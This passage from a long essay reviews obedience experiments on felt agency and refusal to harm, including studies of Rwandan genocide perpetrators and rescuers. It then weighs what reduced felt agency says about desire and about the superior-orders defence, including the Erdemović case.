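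The correlation among cadets may come partly from the scoring. Standardising compares each man's estimates with his own average, so his score for refusals depends on how often he refuses. If two cadets both judge intervals to be 60 ms longer when they refuse, one who refuses on 10 of 100 trials gives estimates for refusals that are 54 ms above his overall average, while one who refuses on 90 gives estimates only 6 ms above his. The second man seems to have stronger binding when he refuses, although refusing affects both men equally. With unstandardised errors, which avoid this problem, the correlation was −0.29 and the Bayes factor was an inconclusive 1.7.

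### Identifying with the experimenter

Some psychologists explain obedience by "engaged followership": people obey because they identify with the experimenter and the scientific project. If so, people who identify less should refuse more often. Le and Caspar (University of East Anglia and Ghent University) tested this on 70 people of varied nationalities in Ghent, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*. Participants were not paid for giving shocks. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure how strongly participants identified with the experimenter, a researcher from Southeast Asia, and split them at the median into low and high identification groups.

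Participants refused to shock on an average of 22% of all trials. Only two thirds of trials included an order to shock, so they refused about a third of those orders. Refusal did not differ between the two identification groups, and a Bayes factor of 0.19 favoured no difference by about five to one. Caspar also found no relationship between refusal and identification in 2021. But even the low-identification group averaged 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the 2021 and Ghent results do not show how people would treat an experimenter they actively rejected.

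Identification may have affected binding instead. In the low-identification group, binding was stronger when people refused to shock than when they obeyed an order to shock, with standardised estimates averaging −0.19 for refusing and −0.02 for obeying (p = 0.041). In the high-identification group, the averages were −0.05 and −0.01, which did not differ significantly. Le and Caspar had considered that people who identify with the experimenter might either pass their agency to her or adopt her goals and feel more agency when they obey.

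The groups did not differ significantly in the unstandardised errors (p = 0.29). Refusing changes both the participant's relationship to the order and the outcome, because the victim gets no shock. The table separates these two changes, using the average underestimation of the interval across both groups.

| What the participant did | Average underestimation |
| --- | --- |
| Refused an order to shock | 108 ms |
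| Obeyed an order not to shock | 100 ms |
| Obeyed an order to shock | 77 ms |

The first two rows differ in obedience but not in outcome, and their averages were not significantly different (p = 0.48). Binding was weaker when the victim received a shock. Sparing the victim therefore seems to matter more for binding than defying the experimenter does.

In the low group alone, estimates were still shorter when participants refused an order to shock than when they obeyed an order not to shock (−0.19 against −0.06). Judging by the published standard errors, this difference would not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The claim that refusal strengthens binding in people who identify less with the experimenter needs replication.

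### Which measures predicted refusal

The table gives the correlations with refusal in the four studies. A dash means that the main article gives no such correlation.

| Measure | Caspar | *When the brain says “No!”* (civilians) | Tricoche and colleagues (cadets) | Le and Caspar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling responsible | 0.30 | Not significant | 0.29 and 0.31 | 0.28, not significant after correction |
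| Feeling bad | 0.30 | Not significant | 0.47 and 0.59 | – |
| Rating of the victim's pain | 0.19 | −0.11, not significant | 0.18, not significant | – |
| Standardised interval estimate | – | 0.08, not significant | −0.43 | – |
| Valuing respect for authority | −0.26 | – | – | −0.41 |
| Moral reasons for refusing | 0.55 | 0.47 and 0.48 | 0.55 and 0.62 | – |

Moral reasons have the most consistent support, but people gave them after the task, and someone who has refused 60 times may look for a principle to explain it. Attitudes to authority are less open to this problem because Caspar's volunteers reported them before the session. Responsibility ratings predicted refusal in two of the four studies, though in Le and Caspar's study they did so only in a statistical model that included other measures (p = 0.048). Binding has the weakest support of the measures the researchers expected to matter.

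The evidence on conflict is also mixed. In their 2022 study of Rwandans born after the genocide, Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama measured midfrontal theta, a brain rhythm that strengthens when people must choose between competing responses. Participants whose theta was stronger before they gave a shock refused more often, but those whose theta was stronger while they listened to the orders refused less often, perhaps because they paid more attention to the experimenter. In Le and Caspar's study, theta before the key press did not differ between obeying and refusing.

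Another laboratory has found signs of conflict without using shocks. In *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023) told people to shred insects in a secretly altered coffee grinder. Participants felt worse after being told to destroy insects than after being told to destroy other objects, and those who complied showed signs of physical arousal. People can therefore obey an order reluctantly.

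### Perpetrators, bystanders and rescuers in Rwanda

Most of this research involves small harms and people who have never faced an order to kill. *Neural Processing of Obedience and Resistance Among Former Genocide Perpetrators and Rescuers* (Seyll, Sezibera and colleagues, 2026) compared former perpetrators, bystanders and rescuers who had lived through the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. The rescuers had defied orders so that they could save lives. The degrees of freedom in the supplementary statistics imply about 43 perpetrators, 51 bystanders and 56 rescuers.

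The researchers took a portable EEG system to rural areas. An experimenter told each participant to take or not to take money from a research assistant, and participants understood that the money would come out of her salary. The assistant looked sad when she lost money and happy when she kept it.

The Ghent University press release *The brains of genocide perpetrators and rescuers analysed* (2026) reports that more than half of the participants across the three groups disobeyed harmful orders. Hardly any of the younger Rwandans in earlier studies had done so. Former perpetrators were more likely to obey and said they felt less responsible. Rescuers had a larger late positive potential when the assistant looked sad, and a larger response was associated with more refusals. Many rescuers also said they had known people in childhood who had rescued others.

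The brain result leaves out the most determined refusers. Participants who never took the money never saw the assistant look sad after losing it, so they provided no data on that response. The degrees of freedom suggest that the comparison included only about 24 of the 56 rescuers. The early part of the potential distinguished rescuers only from bystanders, while the later part also distinguished them from former perpetrators.

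Participants' explanations, which Seyll and colleagues list in the supplement, also make the refusals harder to interpret. Some people did not want to reduce the assistant's salary, but many others said that they never accept money they have not earned, or that they suspected a trick. One former perpetrator recalled that people were offered money to kill during the genocide, and said that he had been wary of unexplained money ever since. Such a refusal can be principled without involving empathy for the assistant.

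Apparent obedience could have other motives too. Of the 38 former perpetrators whose answers appear in the list, nine took the money on almost every trial, including when the experimenter told them not to. They count as obeying the harmful orders, but they seem to have wanted or needed the money. Some of the difference between perpetrators and the other groups may therefore be due to self-interest or poverty rather than deference to authority.

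The press release says that finding no difference between the brains of perpetrators and bystanders supports Hannah Arendt's idea of the "banality of evil", that ordinary people can take part in atrocities under social pressure. But although the study found no reliable difference, it did not establish that the two groups are alike, because its equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore, were inconclusive.

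Even a clear difference would not show what these people were like in 1994. Three decades of remembering, being honoured or blamed, and telling their stories could have changed how they respond to suffering. Caspar suggests in the release that living through genocide may change how people weigh authority against moral responsibility. The experimenter also made no threats, whereas rescuers had risked their lives. The victim may matter as well, because people who sympathise with a research assistant may not feel the same sympathy for someone whom propaganda has marked as an enemy. In *On the Impact of the Genocide on the Intergroup Empathy Bias*, Caspar, Pech and colleagues (2022) studied former perpetrators, survivors and their children 27 years after the genocide and still found a bias in how they responded to the other group's pain.

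### Does felt agency lead to refusal or follow from it?

People who keep a strong sense of agency under orders may find it easier to refuse. But refusing is a choice, and people in experiments have repeatedly reported feeling more responsible when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Someone who has refused half of her orders therefore has good reason to say afterwards that she felt responsible, even if she felt no more responsible than anyone else when the session began. Moral conviction or a low regard for authority could also make people both more likely to refuse and more likely to feel responsible.

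Binding on a refusal trial cannot explain that refusal, because participants estimate the interval after they have acted. Estimates from earlier trials could at most predict later refusals, and none of the studies here has shown that they do.

The closest thing to causal evidence concerns mentalizing. *When the brain says “No!”* describes a 2022 experiment in which Cheng and colleagues used a weak electric current to reduce activity in the right temporoparietal junction during a virtual version of Milgram's procedure. Participants were then quicker to obey orders to harm an avatar. The finding supports a role for thinking about the victim, but faster obedience does not necessarily mean fewer refusals, and the experiment did not manipulate the sense of agency.

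A better test would begin with a block of orders in which only the ordered button works, so that nobody can refuse. The experimenter would tell a random half of the participants that they are accountable for any shocks, and the other half that she takes full responsibility. After measuring binding and felt responsibility, she would unlock the second button. If the accountable group showed stronger binding in the locked block and then refused more often, that would support the view that agency leads to refusal. The support would be stronger if the people whose binding strengthened most also refused most.

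The experimenter could test the opposite direction by unlocking the second button from the start for a random half of a new sample. If those people gave shorter estimates even on trials where they obeyed, that would show that the freedom to refuse itself strengthens binding. Both effects could exist, since a person who refuses once may feel more in control and find it easier to refuse again.

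## Does weak felt agency show that the outcome was not wanted?

Someone who has carried out a harmful order may say that she never wanted the harm. If she also judged the interval between her action and its outcome to be longer than usual, that can look like confirmation that does not depend on her word. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who act on an order feel less agency over the outcome than people who choose freely.
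2. When a person feels little agency over an outcome that she brought about, she probably did not want it.
3. Therefore, people who act on an order probably did not want the outcome.

Caspar and colleagues write in their 2016 article that greed and fear motivated their participants, which implies that the agents wanted the money. They do not argue that weak felt agency shows the outcome was not wanted. The first premise depends on the assumption that longer interval estimates or lower ratings indicate a loss of felt agency, which researchers dispute. Even if that premise is true, the conclusion depends on the second premise, which the experiments on orders were not designed to test.

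### The best case for the inference

On a free-choice trial, the agent chooses a key according to her own goals. If earning another 5p matters more to her than sparing the victim, she presses the key that earns it. Under orders, the experimenter tells her which key to press, and she needs only enough motivation to cooperate. Felt authorship may arise when a person chooses an action to achieve her own goal and then perceives the result she aimed for. If so, losing that feeling would be a sign that she had not chosen the action according to her own goals.

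Experiment 1 of the 2016 study gives this idea some support. Agents gave shorter interval estimates when they chose between harming and sparing the victim than when they pressed the space bar at will with nothing at stake (p = 0.007). Having a goal may have strengthened binding, but agents also had two keys instead of one when they made the choice about harm. In Experiment 2, agents had two keys in both conditions, and the difference was not significant (p > 0.09). The number of keys might therefore explain the first result, although Experiment 2 was small.

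If the best case is right, people who share the order-giver's goals should also lose less agency when they obey. The Ghent study of identification with the experimenter comes closest to testing this. When participants obeyed an order to give a shock, standardised interval estimates were almost the same in the low- and high-identification groups. Standardised scores are poorly suited to comparing groups, but Le and Caspar found no significant overall difference in the unstandardised errors either (p = 0.41). Responsibility ratings averaged 71 out of 100, and a Bayes factor of 0.23 favoured no difference between the groups. This is weak evidence against the best case, because even the low-identification group identified moderately with the experimenter.

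Even if the best case is right, it shows only that the agent's goals did not select the action. The outcome could still be one of her goals. A child who finishes her ice cream on her father's orders still wants the ice cream. In both versions of Experiment 1, at least one agent freely chose to do harm on all 60 trials. When the experimenter then ordered her to do harm, she had just freely chosen to do it 60 times.

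### Wanting the harm, the money or the approval

"She wanted to give the shock" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desire* (2009) distinguishes intrinsic desires, for things people want at least partly for their own sake, from instrumental desires, for things they want as a means to something else. An agent taking revenge may want the victim's suffering for its own sake. Another may want to give the shock only because it earns her 5p or pleases the experimenter.

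A third agent may want only to comply. She thinks a cooperative volunteer does what the experimenter asks, so she wants to press the ordered key because doing so is an example of being cooperative, rather than a means to it. The encyclopedia calls this a realizer desire. Her desire to comply has no particular connection with harm, because obeying an order to spare the victim would satisfy it just as well.

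These agents may behave identically as long as the orders and payments continue. The table shows how they would probably differ if something changed.

| What the agent wants | The orders stop | The payments stop | She receives an order to spare the victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The victim's pain | Keeps giving shocks | Keeps giving shocks | Obeys reluctantly, or gives a shock anyway |
| The money | Keeps giving shocks | Loses her reason to give them | Obeys reluctantly, or gives a shock anyway |
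| To comply | Loses her reason to give shocks | Keeps obeying | Obeys as willingly as before |

Real people usually have more than one of these motives. In Caspar's 2021 study, volunteers refused fewer orders when they earned money for each shock, so money seems to have motivated some of the obedience. A few participants in later studies gave forbidden shocks for the money. In the Ghent study, participants earned nothing for obeying, so those who gave shocks must have had other reasons.

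An agent can also accept harm without wanting it, even as a means. Suppose an electrode slips off the victim's hand and she feels nothing, but the agent still receives the 5p. An agent who wanted the money would still have got what she wanted, but one who wanted revenge would not. Harm and gain were harder to separate in the money version of the 2016 experiments, because the agent's 5p came from the victim's money. Criminal law has its own rules for when someone who foresees a harm counts as intending it.

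### The paid executor in three theories of desire

An executor who gives a shock on command for 5 cents might have been just as happy to earn the money without hurting anyone. Whether she wanted the shock to happen depends partly on what a desire is. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) observes that desires move people to act, give them urges, and incline them to joy when they get what they want and sorrow when they don't. He describes three main views of what is essential to desire: action, pleasure and a form of learning.

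On an action-based theory, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The executor pressed the key knowing that it would cause a shock. But a disposition also covers what she would do in other circumstances. If she would stop once the pay or the orders stopped, she wanted the shock only as a means to money, or she wanted to comply and accepted the shock as part of complying.

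People also sometimes act as if they wanted something that they do not want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Dennis Stampe, in which a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way, though he does not want to double-fault. An executor under pressure could similarly press the wrong key because she is afraid of pressing it. Action-based theorists therefore need more than a match between belief and behaviour, but they usually appeal to the function of desires or to pleasure, not to a feeling of authorship.

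According to pleasure-based theories, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it does not. On this view, the paid executor wants the money but probably doesn't want the pain the shocks cause. After Experiment 1 of *Only giving orders?*, participants rated how bad they had felt about giving shocks on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 0.51 for their time as executors and 0.77 for their time as commanders. They also wrote that they generally felt bad about causing pain.

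The pleasure-based view does not automatically support inferring from weak agency that the harm was unwanted. In the 2020 imaging study, executors reported feeling less bad about the shocks under orders than when they chose freely. If displeasure at an outcome shows that a person does not want it, this suggests that harm under orders was slightly less unwanted than freely chosen harm. That conclusion is uncertain, because the executors may have felt less bad about their own role and no better about the victim's pain.

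Schroeder defends the third answer in his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He argues that action and pleasure are common effects of desire, but that desire itself is a mechanism of unconscious learning. On his view, a person wants something if her brain uses representations of it to drive reward-based learning, which he locates in the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. The executor therefore wants money if earning 5 cents reinforces her key presses, and wants the shock if the twitch of the victim's hand reinforces them. An experimenter could tell these desires apart by paying the same for both keys and checking whether she gradually came to prefer the one that gives shocks.

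This theory implies that a person could want sunny days even if they didn't enjoy them, didn't mind clouds and weren't moved to do anything about the weather. Even a creature that could neither move nor feel could have desires, provided that it could represent things and learn in the right way. The encyclopedia notes that many people find this hard to accept. Pleasure-based theories also separate desire from agency. Galen Strawson defends one partly by imagining beings that cannot act but take pleasure or displeasure in what happens. Neither theory gives any reason to think that weak felt agency means weak desire.

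Other philosophers hold that no single feature is essential to desire, and that a mental state is a desire if it has enough of the typical ones. The encyclopedia lists eight such features, including dispositions to act, to feel pleasure and to pay attention to relevant information. None of them is a feeling of having caused the outcome. The list is open-ended, so a defender of the inference could add that feeling, but people want many things they could never feel they had caused.

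### Four cases

A direct counterexample to the second premise must involve someone who wants an outcome but feels little agency over it. Cases where people feel fully in control of outcomes they do not want also matter, because felt agency is a poor guide to wanting if such cases are common. The table lists four cases that bear on the premise.

| Person | Does the person want the outcome? | Does the person feel agency? |
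| --- | --- | --- |
| Captain who throws his cargo overboard | Only as a means of saving the ship | Presumably yes |
| Lottery winner | Yes | Hardly any over the draw |
| Unwilling drug addict | Yes, but wishes not to act on the desire | Feels moved by an outside force |
| Commander who orders a shock | Yes, at least for the money | Binding no stronger than when watching, but high responsibility ratings |

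In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody throws goods away for its own sake, he writes, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and his crew. He calls such acts "mixed" but more like voluntary acts than involuntary ones, because the captain moves his own limbs and could refrain. The captain may feel fully in control of what he does and still wish he had not had to lose the cargo.

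Translations differ on whether the captain wants to throw the cargo away. In W. D. Ross's version, mixed acts are "worthy of choice" at the time. Peters's older translation, republished by Standard Ebooks, calls them "desired or chosen". Peters's wording implies that the captain wants to jettison the cargo, given the storm, which agrees with the modern idea of an instrumental desire. On that reading, anyone who says the captain did not want the loss has to add "for its own sake".

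In another of Aristotle's examples, one closer to obedience, a tyrant holds a man's parents and children, orders him to do something shameful, and threatens to kill them if he refuses. This is also a mixed act, although the threat is far worse than anything in these experiments. Aristotle contrasts it with a man who is carried somewhere by the wind, or by people who have him in their power, and contributes nothing. In the 2016 experiments, the same distinction separates an agent who presses a key on command from one whose finger the experimenter pushes down. Aristotle would therefore count the obedient key press as the agent's own act, even if her interval estimates were the same in both conditions.

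A lottery winner wants the jackpot but has no control over which numbers come up. Aristotle's distinction between wishing and choosing allows for such desires. He holds that people can wish for things their own efforts cannot bring about, such as a particular athlete's victory, but can choose only what they think is in their power. A defender could reply that the second premise covers only outcomes a person produces, and that the winner did not produce the result of the draw. That restriction is reasonable, although the winner did contribute to her win by buying the ticket.

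Commanders in the 2018 experiments helped produce the outcome and earned money for every shock they ordered. Some ordered only three shocks out of 60 and others ordered all 60, so their choices seem to reflect real preferences. Yet binding was no stronger when they commanded than when they watched. If weak binding showed that an outcome was unwanted, commanders would have wanted the shocks they ordered no more than those somebody else chose. It is much more plausible that the measure did not detect what they wanted. Because commanders still rated their responsibility as high, this is a counterexample to inferring desire from binding, but not necessarily to inferring it from felt agency in general.

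People may also distance themselves from harm because they are choosing it. In the London imaging study, the participants who freely gave the most shocks showed less activity in brain areas linked to thinking about others, and Caspar, Beyer and colleagues suggest such distancing as one reason. This interpretation is speculative, but if it is right, feeling remote from the victim can help people carry out harm they have chosen.

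### Having a desire and identifying with it

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) describes an unwilling addict, who hates his addiction and struggles against it but always gives in. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. Both are first-order desires, meaning desires to do or not to do something. He also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. By forming it, the addict identifies himself with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the desire to take the drug.

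When Frankfurt's addict takes the drug, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. But Frankfurt insists that the desire for the drug is still literally the addict's own, so the addict is doing something he wants to do. On Frankfurt's account, a person can want to do something even if the prospect stirs no feeling in him, he sincerely believes that he does not want to do it, or he also wants not to do it. A person can therefore disown an act even though he wanted to do it.

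This suggests a better interpretation of weak felt agency under orders. An executor who says that the shock was not really her doing may have wanted the money or the experimenter's approval without wanting that desire to determine what she did. By rating her responsibility low, she would then be distancing herself from her motive. Frankfurt also describes people who become passive bystanders to the forces that move them, which closely resembles Milgram's account of obedient participants.

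The interpretation fits ratings better than it fits binding. Participants can consider their attitude to their own motives when they rate their responsibility, but it is not obvious how that attitude would change their judgement of whether a tone came 400 or 450 ms after a key press. This research defines the sense of agency as the feeling of control over actions and their effects. The addict is alienated from his motive, but he may still feel entirely in control of his hand as he reaches for the drug.

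Orders to spare the victim are a further problem. They also lengthened estimates, even though an agent has little reason to disown the desire to leave another person unharmed. Someone who resents taking orders might disown her desire to comply, whatever the order, but many volunteers were probably happy to comply.

Frankfurt describes another kind of agent, the "wanton", who may be a better match for these executors. A wanton acts on whichever desire is strongest without caring which one it is. He can reason about how to get what he wants, but he does not ask whether he wants to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt says that adults may act wantonly some of the time. An executor who settles into a routine of listening and pressing could be doing so, in which case she neither endorses nor rejects her motive. Her actions would feel less like her own because she had stopped asking whether she endorsed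 them.

Someone who carries out an order can also fully endorse doing so. Frankfurt's willing addict cannot resist the drug either, but he is delighted with his addiction. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt holds that this man takes the drug of his own free will, although he would take it whatever he wanted his will to be. In the Utrecht replication, only the ordered key worked, so an agent who was glad when the voice told her to take the money was in a similar position. She had no alternative and may have felt little autonomy, but she got what she wanted.

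The course notes also ask whether second-order desires always reflect what a person really wants. A soldier who has learned to admire obedience might identify with his desire to follow orders and be ashamed of his pity for a prisoner. If he lets the prisoner go, the act may feel alien to him, even though pity may be a more lasting part of his character than obedience. So even if weak felt agency showed that a person did not identify with an act, it would not show what the person cared about most.

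### Harmful and harmless orders

In the 2016 experiments, orders to harm and orders to spare lengthened interval estimates by similar amounts. If binding simply responds to receiving an order, it doesn't indicate whether the person wanted to do what the order required.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the finding by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Suppose 60% of executors do not want to give the shock they have just been ordered to give, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose also that orders lengthen the estimates of 70% of executors who do not want to give it and 70% of those who do. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.70 = 1, so the odds stay at 1.5. After learning that an executor gave longer estimates, an observer should still put the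 probability that she did not want to give the shock at 60%.

The next table compares this measure with two others, again with invented figures.

| Finding | Probability if she did not want to | Probability if she did | Likelihood ratio | New probability that she did not want to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer estimates, whatever the order's content | 70% | 70% | 1 | 60% |
| Longer estimates, slightly more often after unwelcome orders | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 65% |
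| Stops giving shocks when the orders stop | 90% | 15% | 6 | 90% |

The first row depends on whether longer estimates are more common among people who do not want to do what they are told. It would not change even if the longer estimates were highly reliable and the effect of orders were beyond doubt.

Average interval estimates were similar for harmful and harmless orders, but they would have been similar even if only unwelcome orders lengthened them. Some agents wanted the money and others wanted to spare the victim, so either kind of order could be unwelcome. In Experiment 1, agents chose harm on slightly more than half of the free trials, so orders to harm and orders to spare were probably unwelcome about equally often.

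Experiment 2 is a better test because its participants were less willing to do harm. When free to choose, they gave shocks on an average of 19 of the 60 trials. Three seem to have given none and so were left out of the comparison between outcomes. The other 17 gave shocks on an average of about 22 trials, or 37%. For these participants, orders to shock should have been unwelcome about 63% of the time and orders not to shock about 37%. If only unwelcome orders lengthened estimates, each would have to add about 117 ms to produce the overall effect of 58.5 ms. Orders to shock would then lengthen estimates by about 74 ms on average, and orders not to shock by about 43 ms.

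Caspar and colleagues found no sign of such a difference (p > 0.5). But a rough calculation from their statistics puts the standard error of this comparison at about 30 ms, roughly the size of the expected difference, so the experiment would usually have missed it. The data therefore do not rule out either a measure that is unaffected by the content of orders or one that varies with what people want.

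A better analysis would look at each agent separately. Someone who nearly always takes the money when free to choose should show a larger effect after orders to spare, and someone who nearly always refrains should show one after orders to harm. This would need the original trial records, which are not in the file Caspar and colleagues made public.

Binding sometimes varies with the outcome, but in no consistent direction. In the money version of the 2016 experiments, estimates were 23 ms shorter when agents took money than when they did not. In Experiment 1 of *Only giving orders?*, they were 13 ms longer on trials with a shock than on trials without one (476 against 463 ms, p = 0.038), averaged over both roles and conditions. Executors in the free-choice condition decided on every shock themselves, in return for money, so these differences do not establish that people wanted the money but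 not the shocks. The longer estimates on shock trials might reflect how unpleasant a shock is to watch, and people often choose unpleasant things for the sake of something else.

The timing of the shock is another problem for the Ghent study. Participants who obeyed showed weaker binding when they gave a shock than when they spared the victim. But as Le and Caspar describe the procedure, the shock came immediately after the key press and the tone followed 200 to 800 ms later, so the victim's hand twitched during the interval that participants had to judge. An extra event can make an interval seem longer whether or not anyone wanted the event to happen. This explanation does not apply to the 2016 and 2018 experiments, in which the shock and the tone came together.

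### Better evidence of wanting

What people do once an order is lifted is much better evidence of what they wanted, and the free-choice blocks already provide some. On average, participants in the second 2016 experiment freely gave 19 shocks in 60 trials and were ordered to give 30, so they probably would rather not have given some of the ordered shocks. The number of freely given shocks ranged from 0 to 52. There is good reason to think that an agent who never gave a shock when she was free to choose did not want to give one under orders, whatever her interval estimates, but much less reason to think this of an agent who freely gave 52.

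Free choices are an imperfect guide to what agents wanted. Some agents were retaliating, and in later studies some said they obeyed because they could spare the victim in the free-choice blocks. Free choices also don't show whether an agent wanted the pain or the money. Varying the payment would help to tell. An agent who gives shocks for 5 cents but not for nothing wants the money, while one who gives them even when each costs her 5 cents apparently wants something about the shock itself.

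Experimenters could also let participants pay to avoid an order. Suppose each participant earns a fixed sum for the session and, before each trial, can give up part of it to cancel the order she has just heard, so that nothing happens to the victim. If she would pay up to 10 cents to cancel an order to shock but only 2 cents to cancel an order to spare, about 2 cents reflects her dislike of taking orders and the other 8 cents her aversion to giving the shock. If she would pay up to 10 cents in both cases, she dislikes being ordered about and has shown no particular concern for the victim. Interval estimates have not separated these attitudes so far.

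Effort is another possible measure. The experimenter could make the key fail on some trials and tell participants that they may try again but need not. A participant who wants the money has a reason to press again. One who wants only to comply may feel that a single press was enough, and one who dislikes hurting people will be relieved. The key should also fail on some orders to spare the victim, since some people are more persistent than others. If trying again required squeezing a handle hard, the force each person was willing to use would also indicate how much she wanted the result.

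How people react when they learn what they have done can also indicate whether they wanted it. Aristotle holds that someone who acts out of ignorance acts involuntarily only if she is pained by it and regrets it. If she feels no regret, he calls her merely "not voluntary". Executors under orders know what they are doing, so his rule does not apply to them directly, but a similar test is possible. After the session, the experimenter could say that a fault had prevented half of the shocks and watch whether the participant seemed relieved, indifferent or disappointed. This would require deception, which Caspar and colleagues have mostly tried to avoid.

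The second 2016 experiment asked participants to estimate, on a scale from "almost never" to "almost all the time", how many of the orders they would have refused if given the chance. The main article does not report their answers. Such answers are open to the same bias as other self-reports, because participants face no consequences for saying afterwards that they would have refused. An answer of "almost never" is also ambiguous, since it could come from someone who wanted the money or from someone who wanted to be a good volunteer.

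The answers would be more useful combined with the interval estimates. If weak felt agency were a sign that the harm was unwanted, the participants who most wished to disobey should have shown the largest effect when ordered to give a shock, and a smaller one when ordered not to. This comparison is essential because people who dislike all orders might show a large effect in both cases.

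## The superior-orders defence and evidence about felt agency

A defendant who pleads superior orders argues that a court should acquit her, or punish her less, because a superior ordered her to commit the crime. Defendants still use this argument long after Nuremberg. Vallini (2026), a professor of criminal law at Pisa, is planning a book on why people accused of international crimes constantly invoke it. Evidence that people feel less agency under orders can help such a defendant only if some legal rule depends on that feeling.

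### The legal texts

The Charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, does not accept superior orders as a full defence. Under Article 8, reprinted in Yad Vashem's *Jurisdiction and General Principles*, defendants remain responsible for acts they were ordered to commit, but the judges may treat the order as a reason for a lighter sentence if they decide that justice requires it. Under Article 7, high office neither excuses a defendant nor reduces the punishment.

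The Nuremberg judges wrote that the true test was not whether an order existed but "whether moral choice was in fact possible", in a passage reproduced on the history website PHDN. The words "in fact" point to the choices a defendant actually had. A person can feel that he has no choice when he does, so evidence that a defendant felt unfree does not by itself show that moral choice was impossible.

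The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), allows a narrow defence. Under Article 33, one of the ICC's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, an order relieves a person of responsibility only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. She had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior who gave the order.
2. She did not know that the order was unlawful.
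3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence is available only for other crimes, such as war crimes. A soldier who seizes a farmer's truck on orders might meet all three conditions if she believes that military necessity makes the seizure lawful. Knowing that it is unlawful would rule out the defence even if she hardly felt that the seizure was her own doing, whereas feeling fully in control would not.

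Duress is a separate plea, which under Article 31 of the Rome Statute requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the defendant or someone else. The defendant must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one she is trying to avoid.

Orders and threats often come together in war, but Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, stresses that they need not. A superior may give an order without threatening anyone, and a fellow soldier with no authority may make a threat. A soldier who receives a manifestly unlawful order must refuse it. She can plead duress only if her superior then repeats the order under a threat to life or limb. The "coercive" orders in the experiments came without threats, so they resemble superior orders rather than duress. Brigaglia avoids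 the word "coercion" for this reason and describes the experiments as studies of obedience.

### A voluntary act and a guilty mind

Before a court considers any defence, the prosecution normally has to prove a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind. An act is not voluntary in this sense if someone physically forces the defendant's body to move. The Ethiopian penal code of 1957, for example, exempts people from punishment for what they do under physical coercion they could not possibly resist. When the coercion is "moral", the court may reduce the penalty or impose none.

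By this test, an agent who pressed a key on command in the 2016 experiments acted voluntarily, and one whose finger the experimenter pushed down did not, even if their interval estimates were the same. A feeling of agency does not make an act voluntary either. Nobody would convict a person of someone else's crime just because the other person's hand movements had felt like her own.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends her conduct if she means to engage in it, and intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. By that standard, an executor who presses the shock key for 5 cents intends the shock, even if she would gladly have earned the money without it. She also knows what the key does, regardless of whether the tone seems to come 420 or 480 ms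 later.

A lost feeling of control could matter if it were a symptom of a real loss of control. Article 31 excludes responsibility when a mental disease or defect destroys a person's capacity to control her conduct, or to understand its nature or unlawfulness. A patient who reports that an outside force moves her hands may be describing such a condition, but the court would still have to establish that she had lost that capacity. The volunteers in the experiments, by contrast, were students who followed a complicated procedure for hundreds of trials. Article 31 also lets the ICC consider grounds that it does not list, but only if they come from the law the court applies, which does not include laboratory findings.

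### The Erdemović case

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) dealt with Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who had acted under both orders and a threat. He was a 23-year-old private in the Bosnian Serb army when it captured the town of Srebrenica in July 1995. According to the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Judgement* (1997), he and seven others went to a farm near Pilica on 16 July without knowing what their task was. Buses then brought in Muslim men and boys, and the firing squad killed some 1,200 of them in about five hours. Erdemović believed he had shot about 70.

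Erdemović testified that he refused at first. His commander, Brano Gojković, told him that he could hand over his rifle and stand in line with the victims. Erdemović was sure that he would have died if he had kept refusing, and he also feared for his wife and baby son.

Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and in November 1996 the trial judges sentenced him to ten years in prison. They did not reduce his sentence for duress because only his own testimony supported it. Evidence that he felt little agency would not have corroborated that testimony, since it cannot show whether Gojković threatened him. The judges also held that two psychiatric reports written in 1996 allowed no conclusions about his mental condition at the time of the killings. A test of his time perception in 1996 would not have established that condition either.

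On appeal, Erdemović's lawyer argued that the order had affected his will so strongly that he lost control of his behaviour and his personality was "shattered". This is the closest the case came to an argument about felt agency. The lawyer asked for new evidence, including an ethics professor's opinion on whether an ordinary soldier can make a moral choice under orders in wartime and a new evaluation of Erdemović's mental condition during the killings.

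The Appeals Chamber refused both. It found the evidence irrelevant to the appeal. It also said that the defence should have produced the evidence earlier and had not indicated what the experts would say. The Chamber would probably have refused research on the sense of agency too. But because some of its reasons were procedural, the refusal does not settle whether a trial court should hear such evidence.

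The judges ruled, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people and can only reduce his sentence. After that ruling, even proof that Erdemović would have been shot for refusing could not have led to an acquittal, so proof that he felt little control could hardly have helped him more. The judges also found, by four votes to one, that he had not understood his plea, and sent the case back so that he could plead again.

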